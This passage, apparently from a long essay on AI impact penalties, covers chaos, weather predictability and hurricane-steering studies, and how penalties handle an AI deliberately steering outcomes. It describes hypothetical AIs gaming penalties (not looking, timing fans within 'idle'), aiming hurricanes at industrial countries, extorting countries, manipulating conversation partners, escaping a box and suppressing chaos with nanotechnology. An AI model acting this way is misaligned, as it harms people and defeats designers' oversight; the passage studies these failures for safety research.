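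Setting p₊ equal to p₋ needs some justification. Lenman objects that it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours one over another. The principle can contradict itself, because the probabilities it gives depend on how the possibilities are divided. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, red has a probability of one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when the options are ten colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle, and that some version must be right for cases like a coin that nobody has examined. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that we can't defend the principle independently, but that practical reasoning would collapse without it.

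For physical chaos, a designer can sometimes calculate that the two directions are equally likely, as in the doubling map, instead of appealing to indifference. Shiller makes a related argument about history: if chance events are everywhere, each action leaves open an enormous number of futures, which resemble a random sample of all the futures that were possible before. Large random samples from the same population look alike, so two actions lead to nearly the same forecast for any coarse question. Similarly, placing the three of diamonds on top of a deck makes no difference to the next draw if someone shuffles the deck first.

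The closest match in the bit model is an outcome chosen by a separate coin toss for each detailed state. Describing the order of a deck of cards takes about 226 bits. With that many bits, one bit has an influence of about ½ on such an outcome, but its average effect is typically about 10⁻³⁴ (derived here). Shiller relies on objective chance, but for a penalty that compares forecasts, the agent's ignorance is enough.

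Shiller also gives an example with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. Whenever a coin lands against its bias, the tosser switches to the other coin. After a hundred tosses, the final result agrees with the first coin's bias a little less than 51% of the time. This is von Neumann's chain with a 2% error rate. Each toss multiplies the correlation with the first coin's bias by 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and 0.96¹⁰⁰ is about 0.017. Like the chain, Shiller's argument doesn't apply to effects that something copies or repairs along the way. Shiller accepts that some special actions have lasting effects and denies only that routine ones do.

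Even an average effect of exactly zero doesn't satisfy everyone. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, point out that many moral theories give more weight to doing harm than to providing an equal benefit. A drive to the supermarket may eventually cause hundreds or thousands of fatal accidents and prevent about as many others. If a harm counts w times as much as a benefit, and each has probability I/2, where I is the influence, the expected moral cost is

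(w − 1) × I/2.

For any w above 1, the penalty grows with the influence (the formula is derived here). Such a theory implies that a driver should stay at home, much as an AI that forecasts the difference from an idle baseline should stay idle. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and use it as an argument against those theories.

MacAskill and Mogensen consider the defence that the drive leaves nobody worse off in expectation, and reject it with the example of an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian if that is necessary to save a larger number of patients. Everyone in the town might have a better chance of survival with this ambulance, but they think it would still be wrong for the town to use it. The example is not quite like a butterfly effect, because when the ambulance reaches the pedestrian, its AI can identify the person it is about to kill, and a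 penalty that compares forecasts at that moment would register the death. The driver can never foresee the victims of the trip to the supermarket.

Greaves uses the term "simple cluelessness" for cases where the unknowns balance. In "complex cluelessness", we have some reasons to expect the unforeseen effects of one option to be better, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is paying for bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives probably affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad.

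A penalty can easily treat complex cluelessness as if it were simple. Suppose half of an AI's models predict that a farming policy would raise the chance of a famine from 50% to 80%, and the other half predict that it would lower the chance to 20%. If the AI averages the models' forecasts before comparing them with the 50% baseline, the measured impact is zero, even though every model predicts a change of 30 percentage points.

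Greaves suggests representing complex cluelessness by a set of probability functions rather than one. A penalty could then compare forecasts within each function and take the largest result. The farming policy would score 0.3, and breakfast would score zero if every function in the set treats its possible effects symmetrically (derived here). This rule depends on Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness, which *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues fails.

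Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, explains the distinction by how much an effect depends on background conditions. A light switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather, but helping the old lady leads to a particular child's birth only if countless other details are exactly right. Simple cluelessness usually involves fragile effects like the second, and Friederich thinks we may ignore them, partly because thousands of other details are just as much "the" cause.

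That reason alone would also excuse the bribe in a tied election, since every other vote mattered just as much. A better guide is whether an effect keeps the same direction when other details change. A bribe pushes the result towards Alice whatever the other details are, though they determine whether it changes who wins.

Friederich describes one exception, where a traveller named Alice has to catch a boat and comes to a fork with no signpost. She has no reason to prefer either road, so her cluelessness is simple, but which road leads to the harbour doesn't depend on small details. The unlabelled lever at the dam is the same kind of case. Comparing forecasts gives an impact of zero in both cases, but Friederich's distinction separates them from the butterfly effect.

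A penalty could use this distinction by relying on what an observer with a good but imperfect record would predict, whenever the AI itself knows less than that observer (derived here). With 5% errors in the record, the lever would score 0.9 whichever way it is set, so the AI would gain nothing by not looking at the setting. The parity of 101 bits would still score almost zero.

Between these extremes, the result depends on the error rate the designers choose. With 5% errors, the observer would foresee an effect of 0.39 for a parity of ten bits and 0.08 for a parity of 25 bits. With 1% errors, the figures would be 0.83 and 0.62. Friederich also regards the distinction between robust and fragile causes as a matter of degree.

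## How far real chaotic systems can be predicted and steered

In a real system, an observer's error rate depends on how accurately they can measure things like clouds or voters, and on how fast small errors grow. It can't simply be set at 1% or 5%, as it can for an imaginary observer. The atmosphere is the best-studied case, because forecasters test their predictions against it every day and have argued about the limits of prediction for sixty years.

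### The two-week limit

In the doubling map, an agent can predict as far ahead as it likes if it measures enough digits of the starting state, because each extra binary digit adds one step. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this is not true of the atmosphere. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) summarizes his argument that, in a simplified model of turbulence, errors in small features spread to larger ones so quickly that even the largest features become unpredictable after about two weeks, however small the initial errors.

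This can happen because small features change faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from features of one size to the largest ones, which are twice as big, and that each step further down in size takes 30% less time than the one above it. An error that starts in tiny features then needs 4 + 2.8 + 1.96 + … days to reach the largest. That sum never exceeds 13.3 days, so measuring ever finer details gains less and less. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

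Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week estimate for weather prediction to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in whose early global model errors doubled every five days. They add that Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction-like losses and the process that drives storms outside the tropics, a criticism Lorenz later accepted. More realistic models have raised the estimate only modestly. In one, cutting today's measurement errors by a factor of ten extended useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

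Selz and Craig studied how small errors grow in ICON, a physics-based weather model. They ran several simulations whose starting conditions differed by only 0.1% of today's uncertainty, and measured the energy of the resulting differences in wind. In the most detailed version of the model, this energy grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mostly where it was raining. After two days it was doubling about once a day. They also tried starting errors of other sizes in coarser versions. Reducing the errors steadily lengthened the forecast until they were about a tenth of today's. Further reductions helped less, and the forecasts levelled off at 12 to 13 days by the measure they used.

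An agent can foresee its own large butterfly effect only if it measures the world more finely than it disturbs it (derived here). In the doubling map, knowing 40 digits was enough to foresee the effect of a push of one billionth. An agent that knows only 20 digits loses track of the outcome after step 19, before the push matters. The errors in today's estimates of the atmosphere are about a thousand times as large as the perturbation in ICON, and the fans in a data centre disturb the global atmosphere far less than that perturbation did. So no forecaster today could say which storms those fans will cause or prevent, however far ahead they look. Better instruments could make such forecasts possible up to two weeks ahead, but not two months ahead if Lorenz was right.

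### What AI weather models miss

Neural networks trained on decades of weather records now match or beat physics-based forecasts with a small fraction of the computation. Vonich and Hakim used one of them, GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions to bring GraphCast's forecast as close as possible to the weather that actually followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and showed statistically significant skill for 33 days.

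Vonich and Hakim conclude that large-scale weather is probably predictable for at least a month, and that rapid error growth in small features may affect the large ones only weakly. But some of their adjustments to the starting conditions must be correcting GraphCast's own mistakes. When they gave the adjusted conditions to another network, Pangu-Weather, the four-day error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They acknowledge that some adjustments correct GraphCast's mistakes, and mention other possible reasons for the gap, such as Pangu-Weather using only part of the adjusted data.

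It is also doubtful that such networks can test the limit. Selz and Craig's 2023 paper, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that tiny differences grew much too slowly in Pangu-Weather. Their 2026 study tested six AI models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, tiny differences did not grow rapidly, which would imply that forecasts can extend indefinitely if the starting errors are small enough. In others, the differences did grow rapidly, but the growth came from rounding errors and other numerical noise. In two of the models, this rapid growth vanished when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

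Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced the missing butterfly effect to the training data. They used a simple chaotic system, designed by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. When the same type of network was trained on the full data, small errors grew rapidly and its forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather shows the same pattern. Its forecasts are useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, and small errors grow much faster in the one-hour version.

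Their explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small features on large ones without picking up the errors that small features spread. They also trained networks to run backwards, and one network "predicted" the weather up to 6.5 days into the past. This should be practically impossible in the real atmosphere, where running friction in reverse makes small errors grow very quickly.

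I think these experiments favour a predictability limit of about two weeks. The system with 264 variables has the butterfly effect, but a network trained on coarse data from it does not reproduce the effect. The effect's absence from GraphCast is therefore weak evidence that the atmosphere lacks it.

An AI that relied on such a network could forecast the weather well but still be bad at predicting its own effect on the weather (derived here). If it simulated next week with and without a small disturbance, the two simulations would stay similar for longer than the real weather would in the two cases.

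### Turning Hurricane Fiona into Hurricane Sandy

Hurricane Sandy struck the east coast of the United States in 2012 after an unusual turn west. Ten years later, Hurricane Fiona took the more usual route north and came ashore in Nova Scotia. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) asked whether a small change to the weather two days earlier could have sent Fiona where Sandy went. A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is plausible but has not yet happened.

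They used NeuralGCM, which combines conventional equations for air flow with a neural network for processes too small to resolve. It can calculate how each number in the starting conditions affects the forecast. Hakim and Agrawal used this to adjust the weather of 22 September 2022 in a thousand rounds, each time reducing a score with three parts:

- how far the pressure near Sandy's landfall point was from a very low target 48 hours later;
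- the size of the changes to the starting temperatures;
- how fast the simulated weather changed in the first hour, to discourage unrealistic noise.

The second part resembles an impact penalty, except that it charges for the size of the push and ignores the consequences.

The optimization worked. The simulated Fiona stayed close to its original track for a day and a half, then turned sharply west towards the coast. Its central pressure fell by 33 hectopascals (hPa) in the last twelve hours, which means the storm strengthened. Sandy's minimum pressure was 940 hPa.

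| Changes to the starting conditions | Lowest pressure after 48 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 976 hPa |
| Standard penalty on their size | 919 hPa |
| Penalty five times as large | 940 hPa |
| Penalty ten times as large | 950 hPa |
| No penalty on their size | 896 hPa |
| Standard changes, but only those outside the hurricane | 954 hPa |

Most of the effect came from changes to a trough, a region of low pressure in the jet stream. The optimization weakened the trough and shifted it slightly west at the start, and the trough then merged with the hurricane. Changing only the hurricane mainly delayed its journey north. The same procedure turned four other hurricanes into storms stronger than Sandy, with pressures between 922 and 936 hPa.

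Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 forecasts from random changes of about the same average size. None came close to the optimized storm in position or strength. This may be because, if the outcome responds roughly in proportion to small changes in n independent variables, a random change typically has only 1/√n of the effect of the best change of the same size (derived here). With 10,000 variables that is 1%, and the most effective of 1,000 random changes would reach only about 3%.

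Hakim and Agrawal acknowledge serious limits in their study. The version of NeuralGCM they used for the optimization has grid points 2.8 degrees (roughly 300 km) apart, so it can't resolve the core of a hurricane. In its unaltered simulation, Fiona's pressure never fell below 976 hPa, while the real storm's was around 930 to 935 hPa. Finer versions of NeuralGCM gave similar results from the same starting conditions, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa, but a detailed physics-based model would be a better test. The study also doesn't estimate how likely such a storm is. At one point, the simulated trough was colder than any measurement for that September date and hour at a nearby weather station in more than sixty years.

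### Could anyone make these changes?

A forecaster cannot calculate Vonich and Hakim's corrections in time, because the calculation uses the weather of the following weeks. A forecaster cannot usefully reuse old corrections either, because adding the average correction to every forecast reduces the error by only 1–2%, and much of the correction for one day no longer fits a day or two later.

The Fiona calculation needs only a starting state and a model, so in principle someone could do it in advance. But the changes it requires, though small by meteorological standards, are far larger than any machine could make. They lower the storm's initial central pressure by 8 hPa, which over a single grid cell corresponds to removing about 7 billion tonnes of air (calculated here). The other storms needed initial pressure changes of only 0 to 4 hPa, but their jet stream changes were at least as large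 as Fiona's.

The calculation also treats the starting state as exactly known. A harder test would add realistic measurement errors, apply the same changes, and check whether the storm still turns. Even if it did, NeuralGCM might overstate how reliably the storm can be steered, because it is one of the models that lack a physical butterfly effect. Selz and Craig think the missing effect rarely matters for ordinary forecasts, whose starting errors are large anyway. But they say small-scale errors might matter much more in rare situations, such as when a hurricane turns into a mid-latitude storm, as the altered Fiona does.

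### Many small corrections

Steering a chaotic system is much easier for an agent that can act more than once. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to stabilize such a system with small adjustments. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating paths, all of them unstable, so small deviations from them grow. The controller waits until the system drifts close to one of these paths, as it eventually will by itself, and then slightly adjusts one of the system's settings at each pass to bring it back towards the path.

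The doubling map shows how much less foresight this requires (the example is derived here). One of its repeating paths alternates between 1/3 and 2/3, and any deviation from that path doubles at each step. Suppose a controller can measure the current number to within 0.001, and at each step pushes the result back by twice the deviation it measured. The remaining deviation is at most 0.002, however long the process runs, and no push is larger than 0.006. If the controller can't push harder than that, it has to wait one or two hundred steps on average for the system to come close enough to the path.

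An agent that pushes only once, at the start, would have to set the starting number to within about 10⁻³³ to be equally close to the path after 100 steps. Any later disturbance would spoil the plan.

Both agents need roughly one binary digit for each step. The agent that pushes only once, early on, needs all hundred digits at once, when most are far too small to measure. The controller can measure each digit later, after the chaos has magnified it.

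Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tested a more realistic version of this in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*. They used Lorenz's three-variable model, whose path loops around one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular times, and tried to keep the path in one wing. One simulation stood in for nature, and the controller received only noisy measurements of it, taken every eight steps.

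After each measurement, the controller ran three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current state. If any of them switched wings within 301 steps, or about four loops, the controller nudged "nature" at each of the next seven steps. It chose the direction by comparing a forecast that switched with one that didn't. Each nudge was 0.05 in size, about 3.5% of the typical measurement error. The nudges kept the system in one wing for 8,000 steps, more than 26 times the length of each forecast.

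The controller rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than about two and a half loops, which gave too little warning of a switch. Randomly chosen nudges were ineffective. Many well-chosen nudges also failed individually to prevent the switch they targeted, but their effects added up, and control became much less reliable when Miyoshi and Sun left them out.

Other researchers have extended the method. Sawada (2024), in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems*, repeated the experiment with an algorithm that treats the desired future as an observation and calculates the small change to the present that best fits it. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small pushes to avoid extreme events in a larger system that the controller could observe only partly. In *Dynamics tuning with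 reservoir computer control* (2026), a controller based on a type of neural network kept a system of eight variables close to its original pattern of behaviour after the force driving it changed.

A controller can keep a chaotic system from settling into an unwanted state with corrections smaller than the disturbances acting on the system. In *Partial control of chaos* (2018), corrections of at most 0.055 did this for a version of Lorenz's three-variable system under random disturbances of up to 0.080. The controller only has to return the system to a set of safe states, not hold it to one path. The set is chosen so that the controller can always return the system to it after the next disturbance.

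### A simulated cyclone

Lorenz's three-variable model has no small, fast features, so results from it are weak evidence of whether these methods would work on real weather. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, made the first attempt with a realistic simulation of a tropical cyclone. They argue that many earlier studies of weather control were misleading because those studies simulated a storm with and without an intervention over periods too long to forecast, which in effect assumed a controller with perfect foresight.

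The controller used only noisy measurements and one-hour forecasts. Every hour for three days, it chose places where removing water vapour from the lowest layer of air should weaken the storm. Most were about 250 km from the storm's centre, near the most active thunderstorms. The storm weakened in five of six experiments, all except the one that restricted the interventions to the smallest areas.

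Some of the successful interventions covered less than 1,000 km² at a time. In an earlier study, cooling the ocean without adjusting as the storm developed required about 100,000 km², so repeated correction reduced the area about a hundredfold. But each intervention had to remove about half a gram of water per kilogram of air, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%. Over 1,000 km², that is about 300,000 tonnes of water vapour (calculated here). The controller also had to choose new places every hour.

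The controller also had unusually good information, with accurate measurements on a dense grid and forecasts from the same model that simulated the storm. Sawada and colleagues don't claim to have shown that cyclones can be controlled. From 1962 to 1981, the United States tried to weaken real hurricanes by seeding clouds in Project STORMFURY, but never confirmed a reliable effect.

### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

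AI safety researchers disagree about what this means for an AI far more capable than people. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict, for the same reason nobody can predict the pinball beyond about twelve bounces. They accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed.

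AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a familiar kind of story, in which an AI confined to a computer says something that makes its user speak to the next person in a slightly different tone, and a long chain of events then leads to factories building deadly machines. AI Impacts considers such a plan impossible for any intelligence, since some link in the chain would depend on a chaotic system. The doubling map supports this, at least if the AI can act only once, because the AI would have to know the starting state to 33 decimal places.

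Heninger's essay on pinball makes the stronger claim that an agent can't plan a consistently successful strategy if it can't predict what will happen. Critics reply that predicting a system and controlling it are different tasks. A skilled pinball player can't predict the ball's path through a dozen bounces, but can catch it with a flipper and aim again. Heninger had noted that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the board, and the critics argue that an intelligent agent would get around the limits of prediction in the same way.

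The critics also point out that fast magnetic feedback can hold the plasma in a fusion reactor in place, even though the plasma is turbulent. They argue that an agent could also redesign the system, for instance by adding flippers to the pinball machine. If hurricanes prove impossible to steer, the agent could change insurance rules so that fewer people live on exposed coasts. The critics add that if unpredictability ruled out successful planning, humans could not plan successfully either.

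I think the critics are right about control, although there is a limit to prediction. AI Impacts concedes that people can partly control the weather if they adjust their actions every day. It also rejects the conclusion that humans with simpler AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

How much an agent can control depends on how often it can act, how accurately it can measure, and how hard it can push. More accurate measurement can partly make up for less frequent action, and vice versa. In the doubling map, if a controller measures to within 0.001 but acts only every fifth step, the deviation can reach 0.032. If it acts only every ninth step, the deviation can reach 0.5 and control is lost. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would let it wait about ten steps longer between corrections (derived here). For the atmosphere, the hardest requirement is probably pushing hard enough,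 because even the interventions in the simulated cyclone were huge.

AI Impacts argues that chaos in the brain makes people harder to manipulate, since even a perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original within about a second. This would defeat a plan that relied on simulating a whole conversation in advance, but an AI that is talking to someone can adjust what it says after each reply, many times in a few minutes.

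## What penalties do when the agent steers through chaos on purpose

Suppose an AI could choose which coast a hurricane hits by switching on its cooling fans a few minutes earlier or later. Nobody can do this today, and such small pushes may never be enough, but researchers designed impact penalties with very capable AI in mind. A good penalty would let the AI use its fans for cooling but stop it from using them to steer the hurricane.

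In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who led the sushi and box experiments, said that an agent has an incentive to get what it wants through butterfly effects if the penalty ignores them. She said that counting them creates other strange incentives. In 2019 she had said that if a penalty literally counted every butterfly effect, no action would have a low impact, since even taking a different route to work may change who is born.

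Krakovna also said that nobody has a good definition of butterfly effects. The definition used here removes part of her dilemma. Nobody foresees the direction of a butterfly effect, so an agent that picks the direction isn't causing one. It is using the same chaotic amplification to produce a foreseeable effect, and a penalty can in principle count that effect while ignoring butterfly effects.

### Chaotic Hurricanes

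Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, turned an example from Arbital into a test case called "Chaotic Hurricanes". An AI has to cool a data centre on a planet where almost anything it does causes some hurricanes and prevents others, while the total number stays about the same. The AI could do nothing, or it could cool the data centre normally, in which case the new hurricanes would hit various empty places. It could also direct hurricanes at the industrial countries to stop them emitting the greenhouse gases that make the data centre hard to cool. Filan wants the AI to cool the data centre normally.

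To compare how each kind of penalty handles this case, suppose there are six hurricanes a year and twenty coasts, four of them industrial. Normal cooling reassigns each hurricane to a random coast. The AI that aims the hurricanes spreads them evenly over the four industrial coasts.

| Measure | Does nothing | Cools normally | Aims the hurricanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the expected number of hurricanes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
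| Change in the expected number that hit industrial coasts | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Expected number that hit a different coast than they would have | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Counting hurricanes doesn't reveal the attack, and forecasting the difference gives the attack the same score as ordinary cooling. Comparing forecasts gives the right answer, as long as the listed outcomes include hurricanes hitting industrial coasts.

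But the penalty for normal cooling is zero only if the AI doesn't know where normal cooling will send the hurricanes. An AI that can aim them probably does know. If it does, comparing forecasts gives a large penalty to everything it might do, including normal cooling.

### An action and a hidden coin

The simplest model of this problem has one action and one hidden coin, which plays the same role as the capricious voter's mood (model and results derived here). Let x be +1 if the AI runs its fans and −1 if it stays idle. Let m be a fair coin, +1 or −1, representing everything about the atmosphere that determines which way the fans will push the weather. A hurricane hits the city if x × m = +1.

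If the AI can't see the coin, the city's risk is 50% whatever the AI does. If it sees the coin and wants the hurricane, it can set x equal to m and the hurricane always happens. A penalty that compares forecasts for the AI's action with forecasts for an idle AI therefore depends on when the AI makes the forecasts.

| Plan | Chance of a hurricane | Penalty computed before the AI looks | Average penalty computed when it acts |
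|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the fans without looking at the coin | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Looks, then runs the fans anyway | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Looks, then does whatever brings the hurricane | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The penalty works as a designer would want. Before the AI looks, it can forecast that steering will raise the city's risk from 50% to 100%, and the penalty is the difference. If the AI only plans to cool its processors, its forecast stays at 50% and the penalty is zero.

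After the AI looks, it knows what running the fans will do, so the penalty for running them is 1 whether it wants to cool its processors or destroy the city. The AI that wants the hurricane incurs a smaller penalty on average, because half the time it can get the hurricane by staying idle.

If the AI in the earlier calculation misreads the coin with probability ε, the hurricane comes with probability 1 − ε and the penalty is ½ − ε, so the AI can lower the penalty only by giving up some control over whether the hurricane comes.

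So the penalty should apply to the whole plan, including what the AI will do with anything it learns. This is difficult because the AI has to stick to the comparison it made before looking. If it recalculates afterwards, the last column of the table applies again. A real agent also learns all the time, so no single moment counts as "before looking". A designer could choose the moment before the AI is switched on, but the AI would then have to forecast the results of everything it might ever learn and do.

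Many proposed penalties score one action at a time and assume that the agent does nothing afterwards. These penalties are zero for looking at the coin, because an agent that looks and then stays idle changes nothing. By the time the agent acts, it has already looked, so the penalty no longer depends on its reasons for acting.

Scoring one action at a time also misses much of the steering an agent does through repeated correction. The earlier controller keeps a number near a repeating path of the doubling map by measuring it to within 0.001 and correcting it at every step. It can guarantee that the number is above ½ at step 100. But if the penalty is calculated as if the controller stops after the current push, any push ten or more steps before the end leaves the forecast for step 100 at about 50%, just as skipping the push would. About ninety of the hundred pushes therefore score practically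 zero (derived here).

### Steering that leaves the frequencies alone

Scoring the whole plan in advance also has a loophole. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of two countries, with equal probability. Each year one of them, also with equal probability, refuses to do the AI a favour. If the AI always sends the hurricane to the country that refused, each country's risk is still 50%, and so is its chance of refusing. Only a joint attribute changes. The probability that the hurricane hits the country that refused rises from 50% to 100%. If the designers' list of attributes omits refusals, no combination of the listed attributes will reveal the extortion.

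Filan has a related doubt about letting an AI serve the breakfast that decides the election, because an agent allowed to decide many close calls could have a large combined influence on the world. Suppose an AI raises the chance of getting its way from 50% to 51% in each of 10,000 tied votes. Each forecast moves by only one percentage point, but the expected number of wins rises by 100, about twice the typical chance variation, so the AI's influence shows up in the total (calculated here).

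### Reasons not to look

In the hidden-coin model, an AI that is penalized when it acts does best not to look at the coin. Not looking seems harmless, and perhaps even desirable, in the weather case, but it is dangerous in the case of the unlabelled lever at the dam.

In 2019 Krakovna thought the easiest way to stop deliberate butterfly effects was to limit the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, though she noted that this would make the agent less useful. The limit would have to cover anything that carries information about the coin. An AI with a weather report that matches the coin 75% of the time can still raise the city's risk to 75%. Krakovna also pointed out that an agent with only human senses would overlook some things people care about, like poisonous gas in a room.

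By 2021 Krakovna leaned towards discouraging even beneficial butterfly effects, because they make an agent's behaviour hard for people to understand. In the breakfast example, if a voter called Charlie wants biscuits and the AI serves him apricots, "so that he votes for Alice" would be a strange answer to anyone who asked why. She hoped that an agent with an incentive to be understandable would have less reason to use butterfly effects, but didn't know whether this would work.

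It would work best where steering requires the AI to do something odd. The AI with the fans never has to, because it runs them on about half of all days, as any data centre might, and each decision looks ordinary.

Designers could instead test whether the AI's choices depend on the coin (this test is derived here). They would take the AI's decisions from many days and simulate each with a different day's weather. If the AI ran its fans only for cooling, hurricanes would be as common as before. If it had been steering, their frequency would fall from 100% to 50%. The test needs a simulation that reproduces the chaos correctly, which may not be feasible for the real atmosphere. It would also flag plenty of good behaviour, since a doctor's prescriptions also work worse when shuffled among patients, so designers would still have to decide which facts the AI needs for its task.

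### Offsetting effects it can foresee

A penalty on foreseeable effects also gives an AI a reason to undo them. In the online discussion of Armstrong's 2012 paperclip proposal, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told a story about an AI that only answers questions. It answers "yes", and the person reading the answer sneezes, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, escapes from its computer and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

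This can happen in the hidden-coin model. If m = −1, the hurricane destroys the city when the AI is idle, and running the fans saves it. An AI that knows this and runs its fans has a penalty of 1, which it can bring back to zero only by destroying the city itself.

Another participant replied that the AI wouldn't foresee the effect of the sneeze. The penalty uses the AI's own beliefs, under which the hurricane is equally likely with or without the sneeze. The participant compared the hurricane to the XOR of a million events, at least one of them random, and added that a little Fourier analysis would extend the argument to any outcome that is sensitive enough to many inputs. This is essentially the argument from noise sensitivity. For the XOR of a million events, even an AI that is wrong about each of the other events only one time in a million would foresee an effect of just 0.14 (calculated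 here).

A third participant pointed out that the AI needs to foresee only one such effect for the problem to arise. The AI's answer might complete a proof that leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Yudkowsky agreed and gave a smaller example in which the answer predictably leads a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI goes to extreme lengths to get them back together.

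I agree with both sides of this exchange, because they are about different effects. The sneeze is a butterfly effect, which comparing forecasts leaves out, while the proof and the break-up are foreseeable. An AI that learns to predict chaotic systems can foresee some effects that used to be butterfly effects, so it has more to undo.

Designers can't simply forbid an agent from undoing the effects of its actions, because undoing them is sometimes good. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A penalty that restarts its comparison at every step gives the agent no reason to close the door, because once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome. The agent does have a reason to close it if the penalty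 compares outcomes with what would have happened had it done nothing from the beginning. Krakovna had preferred the stepwise comparison in 2018 but changed her mind, partly because of this example.

### Suppressing the chaos itself

Yudkowsky's main objection in the 2012 discussion was that an AI with a coarse-grained impact penalty would spread nanotechnology across the world to cancel its butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. He thought giving some outcomes more weight than others wouldn't help, because a large penalty over the whole world would still give the AI a reason to exert a lot of power.

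The participant who had defended the penalty replied that the AI can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1 and doing nothing carries no penalty, the AI will never choose a plan with a penalty above 1. Designers therefore need a penalty that reliably exceeds 1 for worldwide nanotechnology but is below the value of the task for at least one useful plan.

How widely this reply applies depends on the measure and the baseline. The table uses invented numbers. The task is worth 1, and butterfly effects add 10 to any penalty that counts them. The AI can build machinery that cancels nearly all of these effects, cutting their contribution to 0.1, but the machinery adds 2 to the penalty.

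| Penalty | Score for staying idle | Score for the task | Score for the task with the machinery | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the difference from a world where it was never switched on | −10 | −9 | −1.1 | Builds the machinery |
| Forecasts the difference from a world where it stays idle | 0 | −9 | −1.1 | Nothing |
| Compares forecasts, with unforeseen butterfly effects | 0 | 1 | −1 | The task |

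The reply fails if the baseline is a world where nobody switched the AI on, because even an idle AI then faces a loss of 10. A bounded task reward does not stop the AI from trying to avoid that loss.

With an idle baseline, the reply works as long as the machinery adds more to the penalty than the task is worth. If the machinery added only 0.5, the AI would score 0.4 by building it, and so would build it. This is a real risk because the machinery is meant to keep the listed outcomes where they would have been anyway. The list needs to include something that such machinery unavoidably changes.

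When the penalty compares forecasts, butterfly effects that the AI can't foresee add nothing to it, so the AI has no reason to suppress them. But if the AI can predict the weather well enough to steer it, its ordinary actions carry large penalties again, and it has a reason to suppress the chaos.

The penalty also needs a precise definition of "doing nothing". Yudkowsky objected that if a penalty favours idleness, the AI can pursue its goals through any detail that the definition of idleness leaves open, such as the exact timing of a display. Chaos makes this loophole much bigger. If the definition counts both fan settings as idle, and the penalty for idleness is automatically zero, the AI can bring the hurricane every time without being penalised (derived here).

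The defender of the penalty had in mind a modest use, in which the AI runs in a sealed, insulated box, the penalty covers only the next hour, and the operators destroy the computer after thirty minutes, keeping only one stored answer. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact penalty still contributed anything in this setup. The defender answered that it would discourage the AI from breaking out of the box to seize its reward, but doubted that anyone could make a generally useful AI this way.

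### Measuring what the agent could do

The penalties discussed so far compare what happens. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation compare what the agent could make happen next.

Krakovna and colleagues define relative reachability in two steps. Let reach(a, b) be the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from state a to state b. They usually set γ to 0.99, so a state ten steps away scores 0.90 and an unreachable state scores 0. Then

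relative reachability = average over all states y of max(reach(baseline, y) − reach(now, y), 0).

Breaking a vase adds to the penalty because it makes every state with an intact vase harder or impossible to reach. Making a state easier to reach adds nothing to the penalty.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner introduced in the 2018 essay *Towards a New Impact Measure*, replaces states with goals. For each goal g in some set, let V_g(s) be the reward an agent could expect from state s if it pursued g as well as possible. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use,

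attainable utility penalty = average over all goals g of |V_g(baseline) − V_g(now)|.

In Turner's view, an agent commits itself by using up resources it could have spent on other goals or by gaining power that helps with many goals. Both have a large impact, and the gains count as much as the losses.

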